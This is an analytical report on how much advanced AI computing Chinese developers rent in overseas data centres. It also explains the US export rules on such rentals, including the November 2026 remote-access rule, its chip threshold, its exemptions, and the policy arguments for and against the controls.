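### Why one estimate is 23% and the other 36%

The lower share comes from an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, gives the study's totals. Chinese developers have remote access to 1 million H100e in 2026, out of 4.6 million from all sources, and would have 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. The study covers the same routes as ChinaTalk: Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggling and foreign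 clouds.

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) gives IFP's shares as 23% for 2026 and 32% for 2027. A Korean account of a Wall Street Journal story, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), gives 24% rented and 22% smuggled for 2026. Calculating the rented share from the rounded totals gives 22%, so rounding may explain the differences. According to 정, the totals are for the end of each year, and the 2027 figure assumes that the trend before the new US rule continues. The 32% is therefore an estimate of where Chinese developers were heading before November 2026, and is no longer a forecast.

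Applying 정's percentages to IFP's total allows a comparison by route:

| | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | IFP, end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million (36%) | 1.1 million (24%) |
| Smuggled | 0.5 million (16%) | 1.0 million (22%) |
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.4 million (48%) | 2.5 million (54%) |
| Total H100e | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |

IFP and ChinaTalk give nearly the same estimates of rented compute. The shares differ because IFP estimates that almost twice as many chips are inside China, 3.5 million H100e compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

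Different dates probably explain much of that gap. ChinaTalk's smuggling figures stop at the end of 2025, and some of its figures for Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025. It also left out pending orders for the H200, which Washington has been willing to license since January 2026. Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s in 2026, most of them as legally imported H200s. At 2.5 H100s each, that is 800,000 H100e, which would bring ChinaTalk's stock inside China to 2.6 million, about halfway to IFP's figure. The top of Grunewald's range, 600,000 B300s, would close most of the gap.

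Grunewald left rented chips out of the forecast because a customer who rents a chip does not acquire it. That makes sense for estimating what China would still have if every foreign operator closed its Chinese accounts, but it makes the forecast a poor guide to what Chinese developers can use in a given year. Grunewald cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle would perhaps reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s by the summer of 2026. That cluster alone would equal more than three-quarters of what the forecast expects China to acquire that year and about three-fifths of ChinaTalk's total estimate for rented chips.

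Official Chinese statistics also suggest fast growth at home. The industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Chinese officials usually count 16-bit operations, which would make the total equal to about 2.2 million H100s. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100s. If computing power grew as fast in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the total would reach about 3 million H100s by the end of the year, which is closer to IFP's number than to ChinaTalk's. This comparison is rough because officials may leave out smuggled chips and may include older processors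 that the analysts ignore.

The estimates also differ greatly on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Evidence from indictments and press investigations supports nearly 300,000 of the total, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. A single case can change these estimates substantially. Zakaria's simulation for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged $2.6 billion plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro.

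IFP and ChinaTalk give similar figures for rented compute, although IFP's is for December 2026 and ChinaTalk's is from April. Southeast Asian capacity was growing quickly, so IFP's figure ought to be well above ChinaTalk's. IFP may have started from a lower figure or allowed less for undiscovered rentals. If both had used the same date, ChinaTalk's estimate would probably be higher.

### Counting data centres in Southeast Asia

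About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. There is no public data on how much of the region's data-centre capacity is linked to China, so Garcia Herrero estimated it from known owners and tenants. In the base case, 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese link. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure for the four countries would be 63%.

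The gap between 32% and 63% shows how much of the region's capacity has tenants that outsiders cannot identify. One reason is that 84% of that capacity is colocation, in which an owner rents space to other companies. In the United States, companies that build data centres for their own use account for 48% of live capacity. Garcia Herrero's 32% is a share of Southeast Asian data centres and is unrelated to IFP's 32% for 2027, which is a share of Chinese computing power.

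The New York Times found a similar proportion by counting buildings. At least 29 of 85 large data centres in the same four countries (34%) have a Chinese connection, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal describes the connection in one place as the data centres having Chinese owners or customers, and in another as the companies that built them having partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. The second test is looser, because a builder with Chinese customers at one site may lease another to an American company. Counting buildings also gives the smallest of these data centres the same weight as the largest.

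These percentages can't be combined directly with the chip counts because they measure data-centre capacity in electrical power. A megawatt can run very different amounts of AI computing, or none if it powers ordinary web servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt runs nearly 800 H100s before counting the power used for cooling. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so the same megawatt provides about 1,500 H100e.

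*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If all of them were H100s, that would be about 1.2 million H100e, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling. If they were all GB200s, it would be more than 2.2 million, well above that range.

The problem is worse for whole countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. That is enough power for almost 19 million H100s, ten times ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country. Most of that capacity must power ordinary servers and less efficient chips, or be unused. Other published estimates of China's capacity differ from one another by a factor of 15.

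An ownership link does not show who uses a data centre. The Chinese company GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, so a DayOne data centre would have a Chinese link even if an American company rented all of it. Sales records also do not reliably show where chips go. Caijing reports that Nvidia bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but Nvidia says that a billing address is not a delivery address.

Adding the figures would also count the same machines several times. Alibaba's chips in Malaysia may be included in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute, Garcia Herrero's 32% and the Times's 29 buildings. Smuggled chips can also be counted twice. If a neocloud orders chips for Malaysia and someone moves them to Shanghai, a researcher working from orders will count them as rented abroad, and one working from Chinese loan records will count them as smuggled.

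### Training or inference?

No public figure shows how Chinese developers divide their rented chips between training and inference. The common practice of training abroad and running the models at home suggests that they use more of them for training, and Garcia Herrero expects China to lose mainly training capacity under the new rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the restrictions would slow Chinese companies' next models, according to Faisal. But Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot was looking for European chips mainly for inference.

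This evidence makes it likely that rented chips matter a great deal for training, but it doesn't show that most of them are used for it. Corvino estimates that all the training in China's AI industry needs a pool of 128,000 H100e, only an eighth of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent. Corvino started from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and added 50%, assuming that Chinese labs understate how much computing they use. The estimate also includes several large training runs a year at each of five big companies, along with smaller labs, state bodies and research experiments.

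The largest Chinese models have grown a lot since V3, so 128,000 is probably too low. But three times that many chips would still be less than 40% of the rented total, even if all training took place abroad. Unless the estimate of rented compute is far too high, much of it must be serving users outside China, running recommendation systems or sitting idle between jobs. ByteDance, for example, has a large foreign audience on TikTok.

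The rented chips may still be the hardest for Chinese developers to replace. Corvino thinks China may have ample compute for inference but too few of the best chips to train new frontier models quickly. Most of the reported rentals are of Blackwells, which Chinese companies can get at home only through smugglers.

### What cloud companies do not disclose

The big cloud companies could answer much of this question, since they bill customers for the chips those customers use. Zakaria asked all four major American providers what percentage of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

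Ownership data cannot show how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It notes that all of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of what they own. OpenAI or ByteDance could therefore be using a chip that Oracle owns.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, shows that public data can set only a loose upper limit on how much Chinese companies rent. The main American chip suppliers sold roughly 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million. American frontier labs use about 5 million of those, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduces the remainder to about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies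 would reach that upper limit only by renting all of it.

King's lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the computing power that Chinese companies rent according to press reports, company statements and other public sources. King thinks the real number is probably close to this bound if those reports are accurate. The real number could still be lower, because a reported cluster may be unfinished or smaller than planned.

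King writes that a million rented H100e would increase China's compute by at least 80%. This is higher than ChinaTalk's 36% partly because it compares rented chips with the chips China has at home, whereas the 36% is the rented share of both together. King also uses a different base. Measured against ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e inside China, which includes smuggled chips, a million rented H100e would be an increase of about 56%.

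Neoclouds are harder to survey than the big American providers because there are many of them and private companies do not have to publish much about their business. Zakaria has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity, but does not know how many neoclouds agreed. Even a complete list of customers would need checking, because a contract may name a local shell company, as in Alibaba's deal with Megaspeed.

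As far as King knows, providers do not give the US government these figures either. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bureau announced a rule to restrict the practice three months later.

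## What did US law allow, and what changed in November 2026?

For three years before November 2026, a company headquartered in China needed an American licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip anywhere in the world, but it could usually rent the same chip without one, because US export law controls the movement of goods and a rented chip stays where it is. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before delivering chips to a data centre that will rent enough of them to Chinese companies.

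### Why the export rules missed rentals

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or its use within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the regulations also apply to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS can therefore require a licence to send an Nvidia chip from the factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia.

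A customer who logs in to that chip from Beijing does not move it. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule. BIS similarly took the view that a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server without exporting it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

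The regulations clearly covered only one part of the INF Tech deal in Jakarta, the shipment of goods to an Indonesian buyer when Aivres sold 32 racks to Indosat. Indosat sold INF Tech access to those racks as a service, which the 2009 opinion placed outside the regulations.

Long reservations were harder to classify. An in-country transfer includes a change of end user, and a tenant that has a whole cluster to itself for five years looks a lot like the end user. The operator could argue that it still had the machines and sold only their capacity. The 2009 opinion favoured the operator, but BIS wrote it long before companies bought thousands of AI chips for a single remote customer.

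### From the headquarters test to the Diffusion Rule

The chip controls of October 2022 depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy them. From 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a seller to get a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country in Group D:5, wherever the buyer itself was located. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The bureau knew that cloud services were a way around the controls and asked for public comments on them, but it did not restrict them. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent chips from an unrelated company without a licence.

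In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. These know-your-customer checks would mainly have collected information, and a Chinese company that gave its real name could generally have kept renting computing power. The proposal did not cover foreign operators such as Indosat unless they resold an American company's service. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal.

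A week before the end of its term, the same administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and would have limited how much capacity American companies could build abroad. It also added the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are not published) to the list of controlled items, which would have regulated the product of a training run as well as the hardware.

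The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to a summary on JD Supra (2025), a site that publishes law firms' articles. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### Partial measures, May 2025 to May 2026

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement about training AI models for Chinese companies. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to provide chips to a foreign cloud company if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train a model for a party headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered operators that already had the chips and Americans who helped with the training.

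The statement explained how existing controls on weapons and military intelligence could apply to AI training, but it added no new controls. A supplier needed a licence if it knew a Malaysian cluster would train a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency. If the customer was Alibaba and the model was a general chatbot, the supplier had no such knowledge, even though an army could later use the chatbot. Ordinary commercial training therefore remained legal.

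The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included remote access in a licensing policy in January 2026, when it agreed to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200 exceeds the limit with a TPP of 36,000.

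Under one licence condition published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a buyer in China must use rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from gaining remote access to the chips. A Chinese cloud company that imports H200s must therefore screen its own customers for blacklisted companies. Another condition limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The required checks gave BIS some control over remote use, because a company that wants a licence has to accept its conditions. They did not apply to chips in Malaysia, where an Indonesian or Singaporean buyer needed no licence at the time.

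Meanwhile, the end of the Diffusion Rule had left sellers unsure whether the older headquarters test still applied. In January 2025, BIS had moved that test, for the most powerful chips, to another section of the regulations and made it part of the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, a seller could conclude that the headquarters test had lapsed too. On that reading, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could again buy Blackwells without a licence.

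The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected this reading on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the headquarters test dates from November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule, so the May 2025 decision had not suspended it. Sellers still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the company was.

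Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in enforcement that may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwells without licences. It also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed. Any gap lasted only about twelve and a half months, the time between the announcement and the guidance. The officials have a good legal argument, because a decision not to enforce a rule's *new* requirements need not affect an older one. But BIS issued the guidance after companies had asked whether the test still applied, so at least some of them were unsure, and a few may have shipped chips on the assumption that it didn't.

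The guidance did not change the rules on rentals. It also said that "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations could, until further notice, keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

### The new control on data centres

BIS filed the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and published it in the Federal Register three days later as 91 FR 74970 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter). The document is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS writes "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

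The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

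The main change is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Hong Kong counts as part of China here. BIS will decide applications case by case, so it can still approve deals above the limit.

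The control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on where the data centre is. A data centre in Japan is covered if it has a large Chinese tenant but not if all its tenants are Japanese. Johnson's article instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

The covered goods include the chips themselves, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Many US export controls exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a server maker in Taiwan cannot avoid the control by putting a covered American chip into a machine made mostly of foreign parts.

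#### What a supplier has to know

Export law defines knowledge broadly. A supplier counts as knowing that something will happen if it is certain, if it is aware of a high probability, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. Under § 744.24, the test is the supplier's knowledge at the time of the transaction.

The INF Tech deal would be an easy case under the rule, because Aivres had found the Chinese customer before Indosat bought the racks. Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed would be harder, because a supplier would have had to find out who owned a Singaporean shell company. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. It also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid the control by selling capacity to a reseller that it knows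 will supply Alibaba.

The headquarters test is separate from the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of named companies. In 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the department blacklisted Moonshot before that date, the listing would not automatically cover Moonshot's subsidiaries. This makes little difference for advanced chips, because the subsidiaries' ultimate parent already makes them count as Chinese.

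#### Linked sites and later customers

The limit covers a Chinese tenant's chips across all "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by dividing the chips among connected buildings. Two unconnected sites would apparently count separately, but a tenant would find it hard to train one large model across them.

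It is less clear how to count several small tenants. In the introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose four unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 250 H100s in the same building. Each is well under the limit, but together they have about 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on both the threshold and how computing power is added up. It also suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the computing power they sell to D:5 customers from the rest.

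The control also applies when an operator finds a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. A Japanese provider might buy 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers, which requires no licence, and a year later want to rent 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Although the chips would stay in the same racks, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer, so the provider would need a licence before starting the service. This applies whether or not the provider took part in the original export.

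In a 2009 opinion, BIS treated computing capacity as a service outside the regulations, and it kept that position until the new rule. Now a new rental contract can itself require a licence if the tenant is Chinese and the cluster is large enough, which is the clearest break with the earlier position. Wiley therefore describes the rule as narrowing the old exception rather than overturning it.

#### The exemption for recommendation systems

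BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, because it does not consider them the same kind of security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run recommender systems for very large audiences. For example, ByteDance could keep using foreign chips to choose videos for TikTok users even if its supplier had no licence.

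Most other uses count towards the limit. BIS says the rule is mainly meant to hinder the training of advanced models, but the limit is an amount of computing power, and the rule's introduction refers to "training or running" them. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand is over the limit even if it uses them only to answer users' questions. Chips that run a recommendation system can later be used to train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption needs a way to know what its tenant is doing.

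### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, and the H100 rates 15,832. The limit is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second according to Nvidia's specifications, so its TPP is 36,000. The version in a GB200 rack is slightly faster and has a TPP of 40,000.

The GB300 is different because Nvidia improved its 4-bit speed much more than its 8-bit speed. When a chip has different ratings at different bit lengths, the regulations use the highest. At 8 bits, a GB300 does 5,000 trillion operations a second, which would give it a TPP of 40,000 (5,000 × 8). At 4 bits it does 15,000 trillion, so its TPP is 60,000 (15,000 × 4).

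| Chip | Operations used for the rating | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 | 5,000 trillion at 8 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

These figures exclude sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia often advertises speeds that include it, and a rating calculated from those speeds will be too high.

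The choice of bit length can decide whether a cluster needs a licence. The disputed contract in Qingyang covered about 256 B300s. Counted in 8-bit operations, they total 9.2 million TPP, safely below the limit. At 4 bits, each B300 rates about 54,000 TPP and the total is 13.8 million, which is over the limit. The new control is not relevant to the Qingyang servers because they are in China, but an operator renting out the same number in Thailand would need a licence.

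INF Tech would have to give up 28 of its 32 GB200 racks to get below the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit. The Malaysian cluster in the suitcase case was about three times the limit, if its chips were H100s.

The threshold is low compared with the deals that have made the news, but far above what a university group or small start-up usually needs. A cluster of 757 H100s fills about 95 servers and could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek took under two months with its larger cluster.

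### Data centres that already had Chinese tenants

Many of the chips that Chinese companies rent were in place before the rule, so the service can continue without new shipments. BIS covers these cases in § 744.24(b)(3). A data centre that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese or other D:5 companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so.

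The operator must have the licence by then, and a pending application does not meet the wording. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat applies to later shipments, and BIS does not say in the introduction to the rule that continuing the old service is itself an illegal export. Indosat, for instance, could keep its 32 racks running for INF Tech and risk losing access to newer American chips.

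The 90 days apply only to existing services. An operator needs a licence before taking on a new Chinese tenant above the limit. Shipments already in transit when the rule appeared have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster call these claims significant "but contestable", and they matter because a company that shipped chips without a required licence can face penalties years afterwards. If some of the chips rented to Chinese companies already needed a licence, the suppliers in these deals may have broken the law before the new rule existed.

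BIS describes the headquarters test as covering chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, and that wording is ambiguous. Read broadly, it includes the racks that Indosat bought only after a Shanghai start-up had agreed to use them. A narrower reading would exclude them because the chips were for Indosat, which paid for them and kept them in its own data centre.

The narrow reading has more support in BIS's record. In its 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS treated the sale of computing capacity as a service outside the regulations, and Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering such access before November 2026. BIS also calls § 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls", and it would have had little need to extend them if they already covered every large rental. The broad reading is strongest for a cluster that an operator bought for one Chinese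 customer and never offered to anyone else. A court could see that customer as the real buyer, especially if the customer paid for the hardware in advance or could take the machines when the contract ended.

### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Suppliers also need a licence to send the chips to countries that required one before the Diffusion Rule, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

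The requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Stan says this exclusion depends on monthly reports. Morrison Foerster specifies that the supplier has to file them, so an American cloud company may depend on Nvidia or a server maker to do so.

Oracle can therefore receive chips at its data centres in Johor without a licence for Malaysia. Nscale, a British company, and Indosat both need a licence to bring the same chips into Indonesia. The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local and European competitors, because the American companies can order hardware without waiting for the US government to approve each shipment.

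American operators are still subject to § 744.24. If Oracle orders chips for Johor knowing that ByteDance will use more than 12 million TPP there, the supply needs a licence because of the customer, unless ByteDance uses the chips for recommendations. The destination and customer requirements can also apply together. A Singaporean neocloud that wants to install 5,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for Alibaba needs permission both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because Alibaba will use them.

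Japan is not among the five countries. A supplier can send chips to a Japanese cloud company without a licence as long as the supplier does not know of a large Chinese tenant. Only § 744.24 of the new rule matters for a deal like Tencent's.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from their countries, require licences for more chip exports, lower their status in the US export control system or blacklist the companies involved. This gives host countries a reason to monitor their own data centres, although the rule does not directly require them to.

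### Chip designs and model weights

Another change is meant to keep companies from replacing Nvidia's chips with advanced chips of their own design. A chip designer usually hires a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC to make its chips. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that any advanced logic chip from a designer it has not approved is a restricted data-centre chip. Manufacturers and packaging companies had several ways to overcome that presumption. The new rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

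BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry that put model weights on the control list. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia and copies the weights to China is therefore not exporting a listed item. The November rule restricts access to the chips used to train a model, but not the transfer of its weights.

### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without their owner needing a licence under § 744.24. The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and an American supplier that delivers chips to an American data centre does none of these. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", which seems to include American ones, but elsewhere in the rule it calls them "foreign" and "overseas".

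Some limits apply within the United States. Under the policy of May 2025, an American company needs a licence to help train a model if it knows the model will serve Chinese military intelligence. The government can also use sanctions law against particular customers. However, no general licence requirement covers ordinary commercial rentals. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have filled part of that gap. Chinese companies may now find renting in the United States more attractive, despite the closer scrutiny there.

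The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS explains in its notice about affiliates that the law authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. That list does not include remote access, so BIS could not simply extend the new control to American data centres. For the same reason, § 744.24 attaches the licence requirement to the supply of chips or to a change in their use.

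The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to remote access, which the bill describes as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection from a different location. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, whether the chips were in Malaysia or Virginia and no matter when they had arrived. It would no longer need to find a shipment or transfer to regulate, and operators would have a weaker case if they argued in court that BIS had exceeded its powers.

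The bill would give BIS the power to control rentals but would not itself ban them. BIS would still have to write a rule specifying the chips, the customers and the amount of computing power. It could keep the limit of 12 million TPP or choose another.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, ten months before BIS issued its rule. To become law, the bill must also pass the Senate, either on its own or as part of a larger bill. That larger bill could be the annual defence bill, since the Export Control Reform Act became law as part of one in August 2018.

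## Can controls on remote access work, and are they wise?

The United States can probably stop Chinese developers from openly renting large clusters, because the operators depend on new shipments of Nvidia chips. Hidden rentals will be harder to stop. Supporters of control want to slow Chinese AI and stop rentals from undermining the ban on sales. Opponents think the delay would be too short to justify the loss of intelligence and the risk of retaliation.

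### What a control could achieve

Supporters argue that controls on remote access would make export rules more consistent. Tan writes that it makes little sense to restrict the sale of a chip while letting the same buyer use it over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives much the same reason for its November rule, which it says should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The problem is also old. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, through third parties.

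The inconsistency is real, but Washington could also have removed it by allowing more chip sales, as it began to do with the H200 in January 2026. Renting also differs somewhat from selling, because an operator can cut off a tenant's access but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China.

A second concern is that Chinese companies could use American chips to match American models sooner and more cheaply, and then take customers from the American developers who spent billions on the original research. Nvidia replies that broad access keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. This is partly right, because moving software from Nvidia's chips to another maker's takes work. But many Chinese developers already train on Nvidia chips abroad and serve users at home on Chinese chips, so they have to do much of that work anyway.

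The military argument for controls rests on China's policy of "military-civil fusion". According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the policy is meant to give the armed forces access to the best commercial AI, so American controls cannot target the military alone. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Rented chips are good enough for training models and analysing intelligence, but not for autonomous weapons or split-second battlefield decisions, which need chips on site.

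A limit on large rentals can only delay the next model, and it does little to prevent military use of models that already exist. Three servers with eight H200s each have about 3.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the 2.8-terabyte version of Kimi K3 and leave some working space. Those servers use 24 chips, well below the rule's limit of 757. A Chinese intelligence agency could also run the model on chips already in China.

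Losing all rented chips would put Chinese developers roughly seven months behind by the end of 2027, based on IFP's projections from before the rule. If everything else went as projected, they would have 6.0 million H100e at that point instead of 8.8 million. With the rentals, they would have reached 6.0 million in late May 2027, assuming steady percentage growth from 4.6 million at the end of 2026.

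The actual loss of computing power should be smaller, because BIS can grant licences, recommendation systems are exempt, and Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. But the rented chips are mostly Blackwells, which are better for training than most of the chips that would remain. Seven months matters a great deal to someone who expects the next two years of AI development to be decisive, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades will care more about what the United States gives up to get it.

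### What the United States could lose

#### Intelligence

Chinese developers who rent from American cloud companies may be exposing their work to US intelligence agencies. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan points out that they have the technical means to do so. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question that Congress should examine before it cuts off access.

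This is a better argument for leaving Oracle's data centres open than for leaving Indosat's or Megaspeed's open, because those two are not American providers and the government may see little of what Chinese companies do on their chips. The government could even see more under the November rule if tenants moved to data centres in Virginia, which the rule apparently does not restrict. That option may not last, since *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to add several more export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

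#### A lever for later

Tan also sets out an argument for holding a cloud ban in reserve. Washington could use a ban to cut China's AI capacity quickly in an emergency, but "can pull this lever only once". If it imposes the ban too early, it gains little and can no longer use the ban as a threat.

Controls on remote access will have less effect the longer Washington waits to impose them. Beijing is pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and it has responded coolly to Washington's willingness to sell the H200. In the meantime, Chinese companies can copy any model they train abroad back to China, and a later ban would not take those models away.

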